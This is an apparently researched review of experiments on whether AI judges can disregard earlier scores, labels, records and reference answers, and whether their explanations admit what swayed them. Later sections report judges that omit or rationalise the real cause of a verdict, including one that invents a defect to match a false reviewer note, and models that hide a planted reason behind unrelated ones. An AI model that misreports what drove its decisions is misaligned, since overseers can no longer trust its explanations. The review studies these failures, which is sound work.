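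The newer commercial models erred in the opposite direction. With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower estimates on average than they did without knowing the outcome. Gemini's were 4.0 percentage points lower at its high reasoning setting and 1.9 points lower at its low setting.

The instruction explains only some of this. Removing it while keeping the rest of the question raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points, but Gemini's by only 0.9 at the high setting. Even without an instruction to ignore the outcome, Gemini's estimates were still about 3 points below its baseline. The wording of the backward-looking question may have lowered them, and some of the situations may have been in Gemini's training data, since they come from a public dataset.

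Jhang did not run one cell of the two-by-two test, in which the models are asked to set the outcome aside when the prompt contains no outcome. The results therefore show how far the models ended up from their unexposed baseline, but they cannot separate the outcome's remaining effect from any shift caused by the instruction itself. The distance also depended on the answer format. When Gemini gave five weighted estimates at the high setting, its average moved from 4.0 points below the baseline to 0.5 points above it.

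### Legal judgments

Experiments on legal judgment mostly test whether a model resists an improper influence without being told to ignore it. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified accounts of six real Polish criminal cases. Each account had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, presented in either order. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both parts, and in half the conditions they also rated it between the two.

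Both parts were legitimate evidence, so the models had to ignore only the order in which they saw them. The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating part came last. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

| | One rating | Rating between the parts as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
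| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |

GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o or the human participants, but the effect remained statistically significant.

GPT-4o seems to have become harsher after rating a case once, whichever evidence it had read. Giving an intermediate rating between the two parts raised its final score from 4.77 to 6.04 when the exonerating part came first, and from 3.54 to 4.24 when the incriminating part came first. The intermediate rating stayed in the model's context, so it might have acted as an anchor, but anchoring alone should have lowered the final score when the exonerating part came first.

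Bessis and colleagues tried three alternative prompts, which asked the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. Only the request for careful reasoning reliably reduced GPT-4o's order effect, by 0.32 points from an average of about 1.5. The researchers describe the benefit of prompting as limited and inconsistent in both models. The question told the model to write only its rating, so GPT-4o could not reason in writing. None of the prompts warned the models about the order of the evidence.

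GPT-4o did resist another improper influence. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The judges' decisions depended on how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant. This portrayal did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, which depended on whether the lower court had followed precedent. Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but failed.

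Two other studies asked models to play jurors. *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) used mock trials involving redacted confessions, in which a court hides a name that jurors may still be able to guess. Hundreds of people rated four pieces of evidence from 0 to 10 for how incriminating each was, and models then rated the same evidence while posing as people with the same demographic profiles. GPT-4.1's ratings differed from the human ratings by 2.52 points on average, Gemini 2.5's by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.36. Claude usually rated the evidence as less incriminating than people did, while Gemini usually rated it as more incriminating.

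Those errors measure how closely a model matches jurors, not how well it follows the law. A model that imitates jurors perfectly will also fail to disregard whatever they fail to disregard. Claude's lower ratings might therefore reflect more caution about the confessions, a poor imitation of the jurors, or something else.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models decide 500 invented criminal cases with and without a statement by the defendant. For most models, roughly 70% to 80% of verdicts stayed the same when the statement was added. The prompt told the models to consider the statement, so this result doesn't show that they can set emotional appeals aside. The statement also may not have caused every change. With GPT-5.5, for example, 8.8% of verdicts became lighter and 9.0% became more severe, but some of those verdicts would probably have changed between two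 runs of the same prompt.

A more direct experiment would give a model inadmissible evidence, tell it to disregard that evidence, and compare its verdicts with those it reached without seeing it. No one seems to have published such a test, so it is unclear whether models can disregard evidence as courts ask jurors to, even though lawyers already use simulated juries to prepare for trials.

### When ignoring is easier

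Models seem to ignore information more easily when they are already confident in an answer, and their confidence seems to matter more than whether the answer is right. Owusu and Feldman (2026), cited by Owusu and colleagues, found that models with low confidence remained open to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while models that were confidently wrong could resist them.

Clear criteria might help a judge ignore an earlier score, just as having a firm answer helps these models ignore information. Precedent may have helped GPT-4o in the same way in the war crimes appeal. If so, an earlier score should have the most influence on borderline work, where the criteria leave the judge least certain.

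How well a model ignores information may also depend on whether doing so improves its answer. Ignoring a number from a slot machine improves a model's estimates, but ignoring a known election result makes its forecasts worse. The reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested were slightly less prone to anchoring than the other models, while those that Li and colleagues tested were worse at simulating ignorance. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards reasoning models both for correct answers and for following instructions, and that these goals conflict when a model already knows the outcome. A judge told to ignore an honest earlier score faces the same conflict, since the score may help it grade correctly.

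Jhang's results complicate that explanation. The outcomes in those prompts were also informative, yet several models ended up below their baselines instead of moving towards them. Perhaps models discount information in the prompt more readily than knowledge in their weights, but the two experiments also used different tasks and mostly different models. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to use the same model and questions while varying how useful the information is and whether it is in the prompt or the weights.

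## AI judges shown earlier scores, labels and records

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested how a judge marks a revised draft when it can see the score that the draft supposedly received last time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the 20 texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, under instructions to produce "competent but not exceptional" work. Eight models then marked the texts from 0 to 5, and a mark of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

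Each judge marked each text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. The third added to that description an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score. The researchers drew the score at random from between 0 and 3.99. They kept it below 4 because a real system would not send an accepted draft back for another round. They did not tell the judges that the scores were random.

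Kapetanovic and colleagues called each judge 100 times for every combination of text, condition and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). They used four temperatures and made 192,000 calls in total, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in mean score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
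|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to +0.038) | +4.2 |

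The intervals come from resampling the texts, so they reflect how much the effect varied between texts. Thousands of calls on the same 20 texts cannot show how a judge would treat other texts.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks when they saw an earlier score, although for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B the interval only just excludes zero. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect, but Huang, Bie and colleagues found that anchors often swayed its numerical estimates, so it is not resistant to anchors in general. Among the Llama models, the smallest model's marks changed most and the middle one's least, so the effect did not shrink steadily with size.

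A small drop in the average mark can lead to many more rejections if many marks lie close to the threshold. Gemma-2-9B's average mark fell by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. The effect also depended on the kind of work. Averaged over the judges, marks fell by about 0.3 for creative writing, factual answers and summaries, and by 0.05 for code review.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark one piece of creative writing with and without information about earlier attempts. Its average mark was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The probability that the mark would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the earlier score had acted purely as an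 anchor, 1.0 should have lowered the mark more than 3.9 did. On this text, GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to the earlier failure itself rather than its severity. The attempt number may also have contributed, since the researchers never tested the score without it.

### A warning to disregard the score

To test whether an instruction could undo the effect, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to judge one summarisation text using only the marking criteria and to "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata." In a separate test, they asked it to analyse the text criterion by criterion before scoring. For each version of the prompt, they made 100 calls without metadata and 100 with each of four earlier scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9). The differences below come from unrounded averages.

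| Prompt | Without metadata | With metadata | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| With the warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |
| With step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |

With metadata, the warning raised the average from 3.817 to 4.043, back above the acceptance threshold. But it also raised the average by 0.255 when there was no metadata to disregard. Metadata lowered the average by 0.429 without the warning (the exposure effect) and by 0.457 with it (the residual effect), so the warning made GPT-4.1 more generous without making it less sensitive to the metadata. The intervals around the two effects overlap, so the warning did not clearly make GPT-4.1 more sensitive to the metadata.

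The averages conceal a change in how GPT-4.1 used the earlier score. Under the ordinary prompt, each extra point on the earlier score raised the new mark by 0.267. With the warning this slope was −0.007, which is effectively zero. A straight line through the reported average and slope gives a rough idea of what the warning did at each end of the range:

- After an earlier score of 1.0, the metadata lowered the mark by about 0.82 under the ordinary prompt and by about 0.45 with the warning.
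- After an earlier score of 3.9, it lowered the mark by about 0.05 under the ordinary prompt and by about 0.47 with the warning.

On this reading, the warning roughly halved the harm from a very low score and created a penalty where there had been almost none. The judge stopped using the number but still marked the text down, perhaps because the prompt continued to present it as a failed draft. The warning's mention of prior scores and revisions may also have contributed, though marks went up when the same warning appeared in calls without metadata.

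Step-by-step analysis did worse. It raised marks when there was no metadata but left them almost unchanged when metadata was present, so the gap widened by nearly half. The slope also roughly doubled, to 0.506, which means GPT-4.1 relied more on the earlier score after working through the criteria. However, Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a survey of six cognitive biases in which Sumita and colleagues found that prompts making a model aware of a bias were an effective remedy.

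### Wrong labels in a compliance check

The same warning worked better in a second test, which used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had classified each message as compliant, drifting, or prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had also labelled the messages and was right about half the time. GPT-4.1 then labelled them again, with or without seeing an earlier label.

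For the 219 messages that Llama had labelled correctly, the researchers replaced its label with one of the two wrong ones, chosen at random. Seeing the wrong label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.76 percentage points, from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there, so the estimated loss was zero, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. The improvement over the ordinary prompt was statistically significant, but the interval still includes losses more than half the size of the original one.

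With the warning and no earlier label, GPT-4.1 labelled 163 messages correctly. When the wrong label was visible, it switched to that label on seven of them. The total stayed at 163, so at least seven other messages must have gone from wrong to right. Under the ordinary prompt, it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without seeing one.

The warning was less successful on the 222 messages that Llama had labelled wrongly. Here the researchers showed GPT-4.1 Llama's actual mistake.

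| Prompt | Errors corrected, label hidden | Errors corrected, label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| With the warning | 29.7% | 22.5% |

With the warning and the wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of the errors, close to the 21.6% it corrected under the ordinary prompt without the label. The label still lowered the correction rate by 7.2 points, but the warning separately raised it by a similar amount.

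These messages were harder, and the wrong labels were more tempting. Even without seeing Llama's label, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label 66% of the time. GPT-4.1 can more easily dismiss a random wrong label on a message it can classify by itself. The estimate of zero therefore comes from the half of the data where the label was easier to disregard.

The warning may have worked better on labels than on scores because it stops the judge from using the metadata's content but does not remove the effect of its presence. This would fit both tests. In the scoring test, the new mark no longer depended on the earlier number, but a uniform penalty remained. In the labelling test, the metadata contained a particular wrong answer, and the warning cut the rise in agreement with that answer from 7.3 points to 0.9. GPT-4.1 might also have labelled more strictly whenever it saw metadata. Accuracy is a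 poor way to detect this because the stricter label is sometimes correct, but comparing how often the model chose each class would show whether it happened.

The measures also differ in sensitivity. A slight change in the judge's assessment moves an average score, but it changes a label only if the message was close to a boundary between classes. The scoring result also comes from a single text, which may not be typical.

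Both tests used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Every earlier score was below the threshold, so the tests did not show whether a high score would inflate marks. The judges had no reason to doubt that the scores and labels were genuine, and giving some weight to a colleague's assessment is reasonable until someone says not to. The results with the warning are therefore better evidence of whether judges can disregard earlier material than the results without it. No published study appears to have repeated the warning tests on the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

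### Records that leave something out

Unlike an earlier score, which is one verdict about the work, a reference record is something the judge is supposed to use, and the judge goes wrong only where the record is wrong. Shah and colleagues studied this with technical standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes numbered documents called RFCs and keeps an index of which RFCs have replaced earlier ones.

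The judges checked answers to questions such as which document specified "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" on a given date. A wrong answer cited RFC 6312, which had been replaced by RFC 6342 a month after it was published. The prompt included both documents' titles, dates and abstracts but no statement that one replaced the other, so the judge had to infer this. In most conditions the prompt also included a line from a record giving the cited document's status.

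When the record was correct, the judges caught all or nearly all of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught, counting only cases where the judge gave replacement as the reason.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record headed as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
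|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. This also happened when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, although 12 of the 24 cases were the same in both halves. The judges did not comment on most of the citations they missed.

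The wording "no replacement recorded", which is true even when the record is incomplete, helped very little. An omission can therefore mislead a judge even when nothing in its context is false. When the researchers let the judges report that the record and the texts disagreed, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, so it had often detected the conflict but still not concluded that the document was out of date. GPT-5.5 reported a disagreement twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

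With the warning, three of the judges regained most of the catches they had lost. The warning said that the record omitted some replacements, so a document listed as in force might have been replaced. This gave the judges a specific, true reason to trust the record less, rather than an instruction to ignore it, and the same prompt contained evidence that contradicted the record. Kapetanovic and colleagues told their judge to disregard the earlier score, but the judge had no reason to think the score was wrong.

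The warning had a cost, which appeared in answers that cited an older document correctly. In these cases a newer RFC had updated the older one without replacing it, and the record rightly listed the older one as in force. The judges sometimes flagged these citations by mistake. Out of 48, the mistakes were:

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 6 |
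| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing one against the other. But some increase in false alarms would be reasonable, because a judge that trusts a record less cannot tell which of its lines are correct. The better evidence for switching is that Gemini and GPT-5.5 again raised as many false alarms as they had when judging from the texts alone.

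The record listed every current document as in force, along with half of the replaced ones, so an "in force" line should halve the odds that a document has been replaced. If a judge is 90% sure from the texts that a document is out of date, the line should lower its odds from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or about 82%, and the judge should still flag the citation. If it is only 60% sure, its odds should fall from 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, or about 43%, and it should let the citation pass. A judge that weighed the record ideally would keep the catches it was confident about and drop some of its doubtful false alarms. The real judges could not have done this exactly, because they knew only that the record omitted "some" replacements. Even a rough version should have removed a few false alarms, unless the judges were confident about all of them.

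Switching is the right behaviour for a judge that must disregard something. Judging the texts alone gives the unexposed baseline, and GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude all came close to it after the warning. It would be useful to know whether a true statement such as "this earlier score was drawn at random" also brings judges close to the baseline when they have seen earlier scores. Jhang's results with supposedly random numbers suggest that this would depend on the model.

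Shah and colleagues also cite a less encouraging study by Liu and Gao (2026), in which models auditing computer code missed vulnerabilities after an analysis tool had wrongly reported the code as safe. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably restore the models' ability to find them.

Letting the judge check the facts for itself may not be enough either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests judges that can use tools and inspect the system they are assessing. In its opening example, two judges assessed the work of moving a database, and one judge's prompt contained a false result from an earlier screening. Both judges confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, which was evidence that the screening was wrong. The judge that had seen the false result still deferred to it and failed the work, giving it a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave it 0.99. A single example cannot show how often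 this happens.

### Reference answers

Many judges receive a reference answer, which makes the problem more awkward. The judge has to use the reference to decide whether a response is correct, but disregard the reference's incidental features, such as layout, phrasing and choice of method.

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six AI judges score 1,056 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse one, with and without a reference. The reference raised the accuracy of all six judges by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The researchers then used another model to rewrite each worse response so that it exploited features of the reference. On these pairs, the reference lowered the accuracy of all six judges by 0.2 to 4.5 points.

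Two of those losses are under half a point, which could be chance. A harder test on creative writing gave larger effects. When the rewriting made a response follow the reference more closely, DeepSeek-R1 raised the response's score by at least half a point in 53% of cases, compared with 8% for responses left unchanged. The figures were 44% and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, and 19% and 4% for GPT-4o-mini. These increases show bias only if the rewriting did not improve the responses, which Li and colleagues tried to ensure by limiting how much it could change.

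The paper concludes that reasoning models are more vulnerable. On the rewritten pairs, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost more accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, but OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini lost less than DeepSeek-V3. The judges were not told to ignore the style of the reference, so it is unclear how much such an instruction would have helped.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a reference they should follow. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark answers against the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference was changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. Under the rules of the task, the judge should have accepted "Bing Russell", but GPT-4o noted in its reasoning that the reference was wrong and rejected the answer.

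A judge in this position has to disregard knowledge stored in its weights, as did the models that had to forecast elections whose results they had learned in training. The next table shows how often three judges marked answers correctly on a set of science questions. The wrong references were random answers of the same type.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with a wrong reference | Answers accepted when they matched the wrong reference |
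|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% |

The judges' knowledge was the cause. Accuracy hardly fell when Lee and colleagues used wrong references that matched what a judge already believed. The problem was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is likely to be less certain about.

The researchers gave GPT-4o a stronger instruction to base its verdict solely on the reference. They measured the gap in accuracy between original and wrong references under the same prompt, which accounts for any general shift caused by the instruction. With random wrong references, the instruction reduced the gap by 30% to 40% across four sets of questions. On the science questions, the gap fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points. With plausible wrong references, the gap was smaller to begin with, and the instruction reduced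 it by only 5% to 14%.

Asking GPT-4o to reason first helped when the wrong reference was plausible but usually hurt when it was random, because reasoning gave the model a chance to notice that the reference was absurd. On the science questions with random references, the gap grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge.

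Models trained to reason did not follow this pattern. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, but the version trained to reason at length lost 13.8. The paper concludes that the problem persists in stronger models, and it does persist in larger ones, but GPT-5 is a clear exception. It never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets. Within one generation, OpenAI seems to have largely fixed whatever made GPT-4o ignore the reference, at least for short factual questions.

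### Beliefs from training

Setting a belief aside may be harder when a judge has to assess quality than when it can compare a short factual answer with a reference. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, built a set of 27,756 persuasive arguments on subjective, harmful and false claims, varying which side each argument took. Judges told to rate only the rhetoric still gave higher ratings to bare assertions that agreed with their training than to well-made arguments for the other side.

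One could defend some of this, because an argument for a false claim often has to rely on weak evidence, which may make it less persuasive. But a judge that rates an unsupported assertion above a well-made argument is not rating rhetoric, because the assertion has no evidence at all. When Zahraei and colleagues sorted the failures into three types, 88% involved ratings inflated by the judge's beliefs. They found the same problem in essay marking and debate judging.

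*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* found similar rigidity in judges that classify requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Safety standards vary between countries and products, so an operator may give the judge its own policy, which might treat any mention of alcohol as unsafe or permit sexual content. The 13 judges mostly kept applying the standard they had learned in training, despite instructions in the prompt to use the new one.

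The same judges did use new facts. Explanations of recent slang and events raised their average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges had already learned the terms. The explanations that helped supplied information the judges lacked, whereas a new policy contradicted something they had already learned.

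This could explain why GPT-4.1 often didn't follow a wrong reference when Lee and colleagues told it to, yet still gave lower marks after seeing a random score that Kapetanovic and colleagues told it to disregard. GPT-4.1 had already learned the answers to the science questions, but it had no stored mark for a new summary, so there was less to counteract the earlier score. If that is right, material that AI judges are told to disregard will have the most influence on the kind of open-ended assessment people tend to use them for.

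Newer models may weigh earlier material differently. GPT-5 followed wrong references almost perfectly, and GPT-5.5 relied on an incomplete record over the texts themselves, although it could read them well enough to catch 23 of 24 errors. Training a model to follow the material in its prompt would produce both results, and it might make an unwanted score more influential. It could equally make the model better at obeying an instruction to ignore that score. An experiment could test this by giving the same recent judge a wrong reference to follow and an earlier score to ignore.

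## Whether AI judges report what influenced them

An operator who tells an AI judge to ignore an earlier score can most easily check whether it did by reading its explanation. The explanation may discuss only the essay, or even state that the score played no part. Courts do something similar when they accept a juror's assurance of impartiality. Such a statement is evidence only if AI judges make it more often when the material had no effect than when it had one. To test this, researchers need a way to detect the effect that doesn't depend on what the judge writes.

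### Swapping labels between answers

In a cue-swap experiment, an AI judge compares two answers to the same question. Each answer carries a cue, which is a label that should not affect the verdict, such as "expert" or "novice". The researchers record the judge's verdict and explanation, then swap only the labels and ask again. A judge that ignored the labels would choose the same answer both times, apart from random variation.

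Two measures summarise the results. The verdict shift rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the labels are swapped. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the cue.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, with these invented results:

| Answer chosen under the two labellings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The one labelled "expert" both times | 25 |
| The one labelled "novice" both times | 5 |
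| The first answer both times | 35 |
| The second answer both times | 35 |

The verdict changed on 30 pairs, so the verdict shift rate is 30%. Published studies define the rate this way but calculate a net shift instead. They take how often the judge chose the first answer when that answer was labeled "expert" (60 pairs) and subtract how often the judge chose it when it was labeled "novice" (40 pairs). The result is 20 points, which is smaller because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

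Now suppose that 8 of the 200 explanations mention a label, an acknowledgment rate of 4%. In each of the 30 pairs where the verdict changed, one of the two verdicts differs from the one the judge would have given without labels, so the labels changed at least 30 of the 200 verdicts, or 15%. A judge that mentioned the labels whenever they changed its verdict would have an acknowledgment rate of at least half its shift rate.

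### How often judges mention the labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark.

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 points. Its shift on stories was 16 points. Gemini's shifts were 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on stories. Labels describing the author also changed verdicts. Gemini's verdicts on stories shifted by 22 points towards work labelled as human over work labelled as a language model's, and GPT-4o's verdicts on ELI5 shifted by 18 points towards an "expert" over an "unknown source".

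None of the explanations mentioned a label. For GPT-4o on ELI5, this is a serious omission, because the date labels must have changed at least 30 of its 200 verdicts. The lack of any mention means less where the net shift was only 3 points, because the labels may have changed only three verdicts.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results on stories for the date and education labels, as shifts in percentage points towards the newer date or the educated author.

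| Judge | Date: net shift | Date: explanations mentioning it | Education: net shift | Education: explanations mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

In every case the acknowledgment rate is less than half the shift.

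However, the title is too strong for two of the judges. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, and they mentioned education even more often. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points depending on the dates, so mentioning a label did not stop it from having an effect. The same two models rarely mentioned dates when judging stories, so how often a judge mentions a label on one kind of work does not reliably predict how often it will on another.

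The prompts did not tell the judges to ignore the labels, and a recent date can be a fair reason to prefer a factual answer. The shifts therefore don't show that the judges would fail to ignore the labels if told to. All the judges in the two studies are also at least one model generation old.

### Why an explanation can leave out the cause

The judges may have failed to mention dates partly because the prompt asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". A person answering that prompt might not mention a date either.

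The prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation and allowed no other text, so the verdict could affect the explanation but not the other way round. The judge may also have had no usable record of what influenced its verdict. Owusu and colleagues traced an anchor's effect to particular connections inside a model, and a model may not be able to describe such an effect in words.

Models report hints far more often when asked about them directly, but asking may not solve the problem of unreported influence. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their step-by-step answers. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time.

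The evidence does not establish Mehta's conclusion that the models see influential information and choose not to report it. The hint was still in the conversation when the models were asked about it, so a model could have first noticed it then. A model could also notice a hint without knowing that it changed the answer. And models may be too ready to say they noticed a hint. When a different prompt told them to look for hints and report any they found, they reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. That figure is uncertain too, because Mehta detected reports by matching words such as "hint" and "notice", so a model's statement that it had noticed no hints could have counted as a report.

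The same prompt told models to state whether they would follow or ignore each hint, which is similar to asking a judge to declare that it has set something aside. The prompt increased how often they followed wrong hints by 23.7 percentage points and lowered their accuracy by 15.9 points. Asking for a declaration can apparently draw attention to the material and increase its influence. A direct test would be to count how often models follow a hint after stating that they will ignore it.

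In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a reason for leaving out Einstein into the model's chain of thought, then asked the model why Einstein was missing.

The models seem to have been more willing to disclose a planted reason that sounded respectable. They disclosed it in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases when it was hatred of humans, and in 14.2% to 70.9% when it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. When they didn't disclose the planted reason, they tended to offer unrelated ones, such as wanting a range of fields. One answer that did disclose it referred to the model's private "think" section, so lack of access to that section cannot explain all the omissions.

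If judges behave the same way, an author's expertise should appear in their explanations more readily than ethnicity. The evidence from ELI5 is mixed. Ethnicity labels appeared in 25% of Gemma's explanations and 46% of Qwen's, but never in those of the other four judges.

### Explanations fitted to a verdict

A rationalised explanation gives plausible reasons that did not produce the verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge with access to tools checked a script for editing a large file. The task required three distinct, non-empty macros (stored sequences of editing commands). When it saw no reviewer's note, the judge confirmed that the work met every requirement and rated it 100% complete.

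When the judge was given a false note saying that an expert had found the work lacking, it again confirmed that the work met every requirement. It then guessed in its reasoning that the expert had "likely flagged" two of the macros as trivial. The judge lowered the rating to 88%, and its final explanation presented this guess as a defect, saying that the macros went against the "spirit" of the task. Someone who read only that explanation would have seen an ordinary criticism.

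Making the judge collect its evidence before it reaches a verdict might prevent this. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting the text that supports each note. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5, using only those notes, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict. Its justification must refer to the notes.

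Five small open models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers then labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of summarising program. The table shows the range across the five models.

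| | Direct verdict | Prompt that lists the criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Chose the "language model" summary, no labels shown | 46–55% | 10–21% | 3–9% |
| Chose the same summary, labels shown | 75–100% | 66–92% | 4–9% |
| Changed the verdict when reversed labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

The labels strongly affected the judges that gave a direct verdict but had almost no effect on those using Proof-Before-Preference. Listing the criteria without requiring notes did not protect the judges from this effect.

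The judging procedure also affected the explanations. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text and measured the share of explanations whose language favoured the padding. The share was 30% to 55% for direct verdicts and 15% to 26% with Proof-Before-Preference. It was highest, at 48% to 70%, when the prompt only listed the criteria. Listing criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a preference it already has.

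Much of this stability comes from ties. A judge that calls most pairs a tie has few preferences that a label could change, and the results do not show whether it would still pick the better summary when one was better. The judge could also see the labels while it wrote its notes, so they could have influenced which evidence it collected.

The results with reversed labels are also hard to interpret. In the raw counts, the judges that gave direct verdicts still chose the same summary 75% to 100% of the time, but in a separate breakdown they moved towards the other one. If the raw counts are right, those judges may have been reacting to the presence of labels more than to their content. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so its evidence supports testing the procedure on larger judges but not yet relying on it.

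### What a mention of the cue is worth

An AI judge can mention a cue often without the cue having a large effect on its verdicts. Gemma and Qwen both mentioned ethnicity often on ELI5, but the net shift in verdicts was zero for Gemma and 3 points for Qwen, though opposite changes may have cancelled out.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a cue as acknowledged only if the model's reasoning both names it and states an intention to adapt the answer to it.

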